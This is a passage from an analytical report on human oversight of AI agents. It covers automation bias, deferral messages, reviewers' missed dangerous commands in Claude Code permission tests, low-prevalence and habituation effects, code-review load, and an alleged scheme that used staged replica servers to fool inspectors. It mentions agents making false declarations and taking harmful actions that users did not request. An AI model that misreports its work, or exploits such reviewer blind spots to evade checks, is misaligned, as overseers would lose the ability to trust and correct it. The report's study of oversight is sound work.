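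In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview, for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the résumés came from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI favoured a group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought poorly of the recommendations shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions.

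The study's design partly explains why these figures are much higher than the effects in the other experiments. The applicants were equally qualified, so nothing in their résumés gave a participant grounds to overrule the AI. No single choice was a mistake, and the bias was visible only across many choices. The study is therefore better evidence of how reviewers act when the information before them is balanced than of how they act when it contradicts the AI.

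The evidence in escalated cases is often balanced, so the LLM judge's opinion can determine the engineer's verdict. If the judge is consistently too lenient about one type of claim, an engineer who sees one case at a time is unlikely to notice.

A modest intervention helped. Participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations with different groups, were 13% more likely to select applicants the AI disfavoured. Norton notes that the test didn't change those associations, so it may have worked by making people more cautious.

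### Reviewers who see no verdict

A designer who worries about automation bias can hide the model's verdict and tell the reviewer only that the model deferred. Bondi and colleagues tested this on their deferred wildlife photographs. Each participant saw some photographs with no message, some with a note that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, and some with both.

Showing participants the model's prediction lowered their accuracy overall. Compared with no message, the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on images the model had classified correctly, but lowered it by 8.7 points on images the model had misclassified, to 41.9%, which is below chance.

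This asymmetry arises because a verdict can change the answers only of people who would otherwise have answered differently. Without any message, participants already agreed with the model on 69.6% of the images it got right, so correct predictions could change few answers. They agreed with it on only 44.9% of the images it got wrong, so wrong predictions could change more than half of their answers. People also switched to the model's answer more often when they were unsure of their own.

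Together, the two effects imply that if the model is right on a share *p* of the escalated cases, showing its prediction changes the reviewer's accuracy by 5.1 × *p* − 8.7 × (1 − *p*) percentage points. This is positive only if *p* is above about 63%. The model was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred, so on these figures showing its predictions would have lowered reviewers' accuracy slightly. The exact threshold applies only to these photographs and participants. But lower tiers generally escalate their least reliable guesses, so reviewers tend to see a ladder's verdict when it is most likely to mislead them.

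Of the four versions, people did best with the one that told them the model had deferred but gave no prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that this note led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but they didn't measure effort. They also doubt that the result will hold for every kind of task.

In medicine, a similar message had a worse effect. Jabbour and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states and gave each nine cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of oxygen or build-up of carbon dioxide. The condition has three common causes, each treated differently, and a patient can have several at once. The clinicians handled three cases without AI and six with it. Some clinicians saw the AI's prediction for every cause. For the rest, the AI hid the predictions likely to be harmful and displayed a message that "the model defers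 to you".

The researchers chose which predictions to hide by checking them against the patients' known diagnoses. They hid every wrong prediction, plus enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the total. No real system could select its own mistakes so well, so this was a favourable test of deferral. The table gives the results for decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong, and for the few where a correct prediction was hidden.

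| What the clinicians saw | Treatment decisions that were right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians who saw the message still missed about as many treatments as those who saw the bad predictions. Missed treatments may be the more dangerous error in this illness, in which case the partial recovery in accuracy overstates the benefit of hiding the predictions.

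Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They also suggest that the causes for which the AI did show a prediction may have come to mind more easily than the one whose prediction was hidden. The second explanation could account for the difference from the wildlife experiment, where each image had only one question and the screen showed no other prediction alongside the message.

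Experience with such tools may help. Among clinicians who had never used one in practice, the share of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher under deferral than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had used one. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so the difference may have other causes.

### Why simulations of deferral mislead

A simulation that reuses the decisions clinicians made without AI would use the first row of the table to predict the third. It would predict that clinicians miss 31 of every 100 needed treatments on which the AI deferred, but they actually missed 42. For the wildlife photographs, a simulation would instead underestimate people's accuracy, because telling them that the model had deferred raised it by 3.5 percentage points. Designers can't apply a standard correction because they don't know beforehand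 whether a message will raise or lower people's accuracy.

The error also affects which cases a system defers. Suppose an AI's best guess is right on 58% of some group of treatment decisions, and clinicians without AI are right on 62%. A designer who relies on the simulation will defer the whole group. If clinicians who know about the deferral are right on only 55%, deferring lowers accuracy on that group from 58% to 55%. The drop from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant in the experiment, so the true drop may be smaller or zero. The rise in missed treatments was significant, and a simulation would not have shown it.

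### Reviewers who do better with a machine's verdict

The most encouraging results come from a task that resembles checking an agent's report against its log. In the United States, a court can issue a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit, often over a debt. Court staff must first check that the creditor's documents meet a series of legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor, and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused to issue the judgment. Staff there spend an average of about four minutes on a case, which is about 55 pages long.

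Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that reads the files and states whether each requirement is met, with links to the passages it relied on. They trained 66 law students and had each review 12 cases, too few for attention to fall as it might over a long session. Half of the students used the assistant. Their accuracy on the requirements was 5.3 percentage points higher than that of the other students, a relative improvement of 6.0%, and they took 25.9% less time.

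Students who used the assistant were more accurate than the assistant itself on six of the seven requirements, though often by a small margin, so they were not simply copying it. Copying alone would have improved their accuracy, because the assistant was more accurate than unaided students on all seven. The students who used it caught most of its mistakes. They accepted a few that unaided students avoided, but the assistant helped them avoid a larger number of other mistakes.

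The assistant did not make students too willing to approve a case either. Eighteen of the reviewed cases asked for more money than the original complaint justified. Unaided students noticed 61% of these and assisted students 94%. The experiment differs from a real court in that the students were new to the work, had up to ten minutes for each case and followed an explicit checklist. Whenever a student ran out of time, the software counted the remaining requirements as met, which may have affected the slower, unaided group more.

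Experienced radiologists can also be quite ready to overrule an earlier reading. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), four of them reviewed mammograms on which another radiologist or an AI had already marked suspicious areas. They made 1,760 decisions, counting each breast separately. They corrected 213 of the first reader's 446 errors (48%) and changed 68 of the 1,314 right answers to wrong ones (about 5%). The review raised accuracy from 75% to 83%, though more than half of the first reader's errors remained.

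These radiologists were more suspicious of the AI than of their colleagues, and their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI. This may be partly because the AI's errors were easier to see. Many were false alarms about harmless calcium deposits, and the second readers corrected 63% of the false alarms involving large deposits, compared with 21% of those involving benign masses. A randomized comparison within the experiment is more informative. The second reader corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when told whether the first reader was a person or an AI, and in 13.6% when not told.

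Research on criminal justice is less consistent than the figures for RisCanvi suggest. Agudo and colleagues review an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, saw a program's prediction and could then revise their own. People changed their prediction in only a minority of cases, when they had already committed to an answer and knew that the program was right just 68% of the time. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people followed a program more when it rated Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. Their compliance depended on whether the verdict fitted what they already believed. Most participants in such experiments are members of the public, so the results may not carry over to judges.

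Some reviewers give AI predictions too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, because the radiologists underweighted them. People also underweighted AI predictions in a fact-checking experiment that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) describe in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*.

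### What separates the results

Much of the difference between these experiments' results comes from how often the AI was right. Agudo and colleagues and Goulas and colleagues showed people only wrong verdicts, and Jabbour and colleagues measured decisions on which nearly all the predictions were wrong. Such advice was unlikely to make anyone more accurate, so these experiments could only show how much accuracy it took away. The court assistant was right in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement. A reviewer who behaved the same way throughout could therefore do worse with the mostly wrong advice and better with the court assistant.

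Experiments in which many of the assistant's verdicts are wrong are often the better guide to how reviewers will behave on an escalation ladder. The law students saw the assistant's verdict on every case, including the easy ones. An engineer who does well when reviewing all of an agent's declarations with a judge's help may do worse when the judge escalates only the doubtful ones.

Giving reviewers evidence they can check quickly also seems to help, but an explanation doesn't necessarily provide it. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make diagnoses with AI advice. Adding an explanation raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. The explanations made the advice more persuasive without helping students tell good advice from bad.

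Worledge and colleagues designed their assistant to avoid this problem by quoting the case files. A student who doubted its verdict on the date of a last payment could open the page and read the date. The assistant saved the most time on requirements that otherwise meant searching many pages for one fact, where confirming an answer is much quicker than finding it. The researchers did not test a version without quotations, so their experiment doesn't show how much the quotations contributed. The Greek teachers had a complete checklist and still corrected only part of the error.

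Quotations can also draw a reviewer's attention away from what they leave out, as marks on a mammogram can. If the LLM judge cites the log line that shows the tests passing, the engineer can confirm that claim in seconds, but may then pay less attention to files that the log doesn't cover.

Having the reviewer judge first has more direct support, because several researchers have changed only whether people judge before or after seeing the AI's answer. Besides their own experiments, Agudo and colleagues cite one by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's wrong suggestion did better than those who saw it first, though it still misled some of them. In Green and Chen's experiment, the program was only sometimes wrong, which is closer to real use. People who made their own prediction before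 seeing the program's, and then gave a final answer, were more accurate than those who saw the program's prediction first and those who never saw it.

Engineers take longer to review a declaration if they must reach a verdict before seeing the judge's. The law students were faster because the assistant had already found the relevant passages, and they would have lost much of that advantage if they had needed to search the files themselves first. The engineers would have to do a full review every time, so the operator may be able to require this only for the declarations where a mistake would do the most harm.

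## What do volume and repetition do to human review?

The law students who checked default judgments reviewed 12 cases each. An engineer who supervises a coding agent may answer hundreds of requests in a day, almost all of them harmless, so the experiment can't show how carefully the engineer will read the last request.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested this before it made automated approval the default in Claude Code in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, where Claude Code asked for their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one of these prompts displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study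 measured.

Human reviewers blocked the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, which is enough to work out how often both did and how often neither did.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
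| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers did worst where a second check would have been most useful, on the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They blocked only 5.2% of these 116 commands, compared with 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 instead of 6. Having a tester review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943, and the tester would also have had to read all the harmless commands.

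Claude Code still hands control back to the user after repeated blocks, so the tier that scored 13.6% takes over from the one that scored 89%. Users may do better at that point than the testers did, since a string of blocked actions is a warning. The experiment didn't test this because it used routine prompts rather than cases escalated by a lower tier.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to swap in a dangerous command. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, part of the drop comes from comparing different people. Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so session length can explain only a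 small part of their failure to block them.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about a deleted database than most users do. Anthropic doesn't report how often they blocked harmless commands, and a tester who blocked everything would have scored 100%. The gap is probably too large for these limitations to explain all of it, but 13.6% is probably a poor estimate of how an engineer would do on their own code.

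Some evidence from real use is consistent with this. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. However, users chose their approval mode and may have chosen differently for riskier work.

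### Commands, plans and code

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an undated earlier article, Anthropic gave the figure as 93%. Most commands are safe, so even an attentive user would approve most prompts, and neither figure by itself is evidence of carelessness.

But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that the same people pay more attention to some questions than to others. A plan describes what the agent is about to do in words the user can compare with what they wanted, while a prompt shows a single command in the middle of the work. A plan also contains more to disagree with, so the gap between 3% and 39% overstates the difference in attention.

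In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found a similar divide. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

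Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands and access to secrets. They may just be more careful, but a diff also gives a reviewer something definite to check, which many prompts don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything, and even a fully alert engineer couldn't tell from the prompt what it would do.

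By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

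### Why scrutiny falls

Researchers have studied at least three mechanisms that could be behind this, and each one calls for a different remedy.

Vigilance declines when people keep watch for a long time. Early experiments used brief signals, which a person could miss if their attention slipped for a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the images in medical screening stay in view until the reader moves on. An agent's report also stays in view, so an engineer whose attention slips can go back and read it if they notice the lapse.

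Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated in the same form, and it depends more on the number of repetitions than on the time spent. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings changed in appearance. By the end, nearly 80% of those who saw varied warnings were still behaving securely, compared with 55% of those who saw the same design each time (Fox School of Business, *Tuning out security warnings*).

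The third mechanism is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of the images, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a search game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

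The effect also appears in experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the women whose images they read in that period had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the women had cancer, and missed 12%. The later session took place in a laboratory with no patients waiting, so the setting changed along with the share of cancers. Still, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the normal workload, so those seven were probably not too faint to see.

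*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but they could tell targets from everything else about as well as when targets were more common. They therefore missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. The researchers found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated.

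These mechanisms are hard to separate in people. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained most of the extra misses when targets were rare. A long run of images without a target is boring, and bored people think about something else. The researchers do not rule out that rarity also has an effect of its own.

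Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, so all three mechanisms could have operated. Vigilance declines and habituation grows during a session, which could explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Rarity could help explain why the rate was already low near the start. An operator can give reviewers breaks or vary the look of the prompts, but neither makes dangerous prompts less rare.

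People can review actions quite well when bad ones are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. One group approved or refused each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. Yan's reported differences imply that people who judged every action blocked about 5.6 percentage points more of the overreach than the model did, though a gap that small may be due to chance.

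The group with standing rules answered about 11 prompts instead of 18 and still blocked the least. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask them, and they usually said yes when it did. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Cutting prompts by two fifths was evidently not enough to make people examine the rest more closely.

### A queue of 5,085 flags

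The lower tier of an escalation ladder determines how many cases reach the reviewer and how many of those are real problems. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 declarations a day and 1 in 1,000 is false. A log check flags 90% of the false declarations and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | Declarations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False | 100 | 90 |
| True | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

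Only 90 of the 5,085 flags (1.8%) are correct. True declarations outnumber false ones a thousand to one, so although the check looks respectable on both of its measures, its small error rate on true declarations produces 55 wrong flags for each correct one.

If five engineers each spend six hours a day on the queue, they have about 21 seconds per flag. Giving every flag ten minutes would take 141 engineers. The five could instead spend ten minutes on each of 180 flags and skip the rest, but if they chose those 180 at random, they would reach about three of the 90 false declarations.

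If the reviewers read everything but miss 30% of the real cases, as the radiologists did when about 1% of women had cancer, they would wrongly dismiss 27 of the 90 correct flags. The ladder would then catch 63 of 100 false declarations, although the log check alone had flagged 90. At the 12% miss rate from the laboratory session, it would catch 79. Radiologists spend more than 21 seconds on a difficult mammogram, so both figures may be optimistic.

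A lower tier that misses more can therefore be worth using if it raises far fewer false alarms. Claude Code's two-stage classifier provides realistic error rates for comparison. At the rates Anthropic measured for the first stage, 8.5% false alarms and 6.6% misses, the 100,000 declarations would produce about 8,585 flags, of which 93 would be correct. With both stages, at 0.4% and 17%, there would be about 483 flags, of which 83 would be correct. The engineers would have nearly four minutes for each flag instead of 13 seconds, and one flag in six would be correct instead of one in 92.

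The shorter queue contains ten fewer false declarations, so reviewers must uphold a larger share of its correct flags to catch as many. If they would uphold 70% in the long queue, they need to uphold 79% in the short one. That seems achievable when they have nearly 18 times as long for each flag, though nobody has tested this on declarations, and the 17% comes from a small sample.

### Dismissing flags and following them

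Five engineers share the queue of 5,085 flags, so each sees about 1,000 a day, of which 18 are real. An engineer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 98.2% of the time. Engineers soon come to distrust the flags, which is the opposite of automation bias, and after a few hundred wrong ones it takes unusual discipline to open the next file expecting to find something.

The shift towards dismissal is sensible because, as Evans and colleagues note, it is usually wise to be cautious about reporting something that almost never happens. This caution becomes harmful when a miss does much more damage than a false alarm, and people generally build escalation ladders for such cases.

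Feedback can increase the shift. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after every case whether they had been right, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. An engineer who investigates a flag and finds the declaration true also learns that there was nothing to find. If they wrongly dismiss a flag, they may not find out for weeks, if ever, and until then it feels like another correct dismissal.

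Without feedback, reviewers may drift towards upholding more flags rather than dismissing them. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories and never learned whether they were right. As examples of one category became rarer, people began to put milder cases in it. Reviewers who judge how misleading a report is and never hear the outcome might likewise start upholding flags on trivial exaggerations.

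The error a reviewer is likely to make depends largely on how often the flags are right. Cases picked out by a first screening usually contain far more real problems than the original stream, as *How one block of trials influences the next* notes of patients referred to a radiologist. If one declaration in five were false, roughly the rate per claim implied by Yang and colleagues' results for coding agents, the same log check would produce 22,000 flags, and 82% of them would be correct. An engineer would then learn that flags are usually right and would tend to uphold the wrong ones too. With this check, most flags are right when more than about 1 declaration in 19 is false, and most are wrong below that rate.

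Hardly any of the declarations that an LLM judge has passed are false, so an engineer who reviews them expects to find nothing wrong. That expectation and the tendency to follow the judge both make the engineer more likely to approve a false declaration. Anthropic's testers were in a similar situation and approved almost everything, even though they had no verdict to follow.

Most of this evidence comes from people looking for objects in pictures, so applying it to escalation ladders takes some extrapolation. Checking a report against a log involves more reasoning, and a written checklist might give reviewers protection that people scanning images don't have.

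### Twice the output and a steady share of reversals

Software companies provide a larger test, because their engineers review each other's changes before accepting them, and AI has greatly increased the number of changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public projects during the first seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest.

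The agents may have improved, in which case approving more and commenting less was reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. They favour habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But good code gets approved and needs few comments, so better agents would produce the same pattern. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. This shows that reviewers had not become more lenient in general, but it fits either explanation.

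*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that thinner human review does not always do visible damage. The study covers a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2, and each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

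Human review did not keep up with the extra changes. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though each person could do only a fixed amount of careful review and approved the extra changes with little scrutiny. Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular, since it drew about 9% more comments than other changes of similar size by the same author.

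The number of the company's reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, rose more slowly than the number of changes overall, so their share declined slightly. That share should have risen if careful review had been holding back a lot of bad code. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

A revert shows that someone noticed a problem, traced it to a change and decided that undoing it was the best fix. A sharp rise in code that broke the product soon after release would probably have raised the share of reverts. Reverts don't capture defects that engineers repair with a further change, or code that works but is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, while changes overall grew by a factor of 1.8. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones.

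The company also used automated reviewers, which examined about 19% of changes before the push and 84% by the end, so the steady revert rate reflects both human and automated review. The rate may have held steady because the automated reviewers caught problems that people no longer looked for, or because quick human approvals had never caught much.

Reverts are an even weaker guide to whether reviewers catch false declarations. If an agent falsely reports that it changed nothing outside its project folder, the code it delivered may still work, and then nobody has a reason to revert it.

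## Does physical inspection settle what remote checks cannot?

An inspector at the machine could find that stray file even if nobody else had a reason to look for it. A visit adds evidence that the log check and the LLM judge never had, and the agent can't choose what the inspector looks at.

Physical inspection can fail, though people tend to treat it as conclusive. The inspector may miss the sign of a problem or misinterpret it. For example, an altered file may be one of 200,000 on the disk, and an inspector who finds it still has to work out whether the agent or a routine update changed it.

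### How much inspectors miss

Researchers in manufacturing and aviation have measured inspectors' accuracy for decades. See, Drury and colleagues point out in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that engineers often write inspection procedures assuming inspectors will be 100% accurate. Inspectors can get down to about one error in a thousand on very simple accept-or-reject tasks, but most tasks are more complex, and typical error rates are 20% to 30%. In penetrant testing, which uses a liquid that seeps into surface cracks to make them easier to see, inspectors have found only about half of the defects.

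The 20% to 30% figure dates back to a 1975 publication and the penetrant figure to 2000. But the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers added to their normal workload, which is in the same range, and there is little reason to think that people's eyes or attention have improved since the 1970s.

The most detailed measurements come from the Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996). Twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines each spent two days on ten tasks, most of them on a Boeing 737. In one task they searched metal test panels for 117 cracks that started beneath rivet heads. The researchers estimated how long a crack had to be for each inspector to have a 90% chance of finding it. This length was between 0.16 and 0.36 inches for eleven inspectors and 0.91 inches for the twelfth.

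The researchers also filmed the inspectors to see where they went wrong. They counted a missed crack as a search failure if the inspector moved past the rivet without pausing, and as a decision failure if the inspector stopped and looked closely but didn't report it. The table gives the results for four of the inspectors.

| Inspector | Cracked rivets they stopped at | Of those, reported as cracked | Sound rivets they stopped at and reported as cracked | Cracked rivets reported overall |
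|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 73% | 14% | 51% |
| 2 | 49% | 44% | 11% | 20% |
| 6 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 7 | 53% | 100% | 0% | 53% |

Inspector 6 reported every rivet they stopped at as cracked, including the sound ones, so looking closely added nothing to that inspector's verdicts. Inspector 7 judged every rivet they stopped at correctly but still missed nearly half of the cracked rivets by passing over them. Search was the weaker step for most of the group, and the eleven inspectors with usable film noticed between 44% and 69% of the cracked rivets.

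All twelve inspectors said they would want an instrument to confirm their findings. One candidate was eddy-current testing, which detects cracks by how they disturb an electric current in the metal. In an earlier experiment on the same panels, a typical eddy-current inspection reached a 90% detection rate for cracks of about 0.10 inches, so it was more sensitive than any of the twelve. But a ladder that sends only the reported rivets to the instrument gets little of that benefit. The inspector who found the most cracks, 77 of the 117, missed another 35 at rivets they had not reported, and those rivets would never have reached the instrument.

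The inspectors also examined 98 metal clips inside the fuselage, 24 of which were cracked. Each inspector found between 12 and 21 of the cracked clips, and those who had done well on the rivets did not reliably do well on the clips.

Inspectors find large defects more reliably than small ones. All twelve found a 4.5-inch flaw on the aircraft, but two missed a one-inch crack that their instructions described and that they could see by looking straight up. A missed-defect rate therefore means little without the size of the defect, and a hall full of undeclared computers is easier to find in a building than a hairline crack is in a wing.

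### Servers that did not work

An inspector checking a declaration may be dealing with people who want it to pass, whereas nobody had tried to hide the cracks in the aircraft. A current criminal case in the United States shows how far such people might go to get a declaration through.

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia's AI chips to China without the licences that US export rules require. The three were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the servers' manufacturer, Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The account below comes from the prosecutors, who have not yet had to prove it at trial.

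According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A shipping firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The manufacturer's compliance team wanted to see the servers at the buyer's premises, so the defendants allegedly had thousands of non-working replicas put on display there. Photographs show some of these replicas in a rented warehouse in connection with the manufacturer's August 2025 audit.

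The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas when the US Department of Commerce came to inspect the buyer's purchases. Before the visit, Sun and another broker unboxed the replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and then packed the replicas into the manufacturer's boxes. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

Prosecutors also describe efforts to influence the people who carried out the checks. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports that the compliance team paused shipments and started audits as the buyer's orders grew. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with the buyer to manage auditors' access, and helped produce false leases suggesting the buyer had enough data-centre space for the servers. One of the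 manufacturer's auditors was off-site at the buyer's expense when they should have been at an inspection, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

It is less clear what either inspection concluded. The compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers in August, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). This suggests that the auditors took the replicas for servers, but it doesn't establish what the audit finally concluded. Prosecutors wrote in the March release only that the staging for the Commerce Department's visit was "an attempt to pass" it. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, went further and wrote that the replicas were used to fool the department. The Next Web reports that the inspector did not see the real servers, because they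 had already gone to China, but this doesn't show what the inspector thought of the replicas.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has argued that the people involved deceived the company too.

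Prosecutors announced a new version of the indictment on 8 December 2026 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The new indictment adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen who allegedly coordinated shipments and used front companies to hide who the servers were for. Liaw is awaiting trial, while Shao and Chang remain at large, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

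### Why staging can work

The August audit needed to establish whether the buyer had working servers. If the allegations are true, the auditors went to the right building but counted stand-ins. Boxes, labels and serial numbers are good evidence of working servers only if they are hard to separate from them, and here they could apparently be separated with a hair dryer.

The arithmetic for upheld flags also applies to physical inspection. Passing an inspection is strong evidence that the servers are there only if a warehouse without them would probably fail. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has diverted the servers. Boxes with the right labels would be in place 99% of the time if the servers were there, and 90% of the time if someone had diverted them and staged replicas. Seeing the boxes then lowers the chance of diversion only from 10% to about 9%. Suppose the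 inspector instead picks 20 servers, plugs them in and has each one run a short calculation. If real servers would pass this test 95% of the time and a staged warehouse 1% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of diversion from 10% to about 0.1%.

A test like this doesn't have to cover every server. If a tenth of 2,107 servers were replicas, testing 30 chosen at random would catch at least one replica 96% of the time. If every server were a replica, testing one would be enough. Small diversions are harder to catch. If only 21 of the servers were replicas, 30 tests would find at least one about a quarter of the time. The inspector has to choose the servers, since a host who chooses them could offer only working ones.

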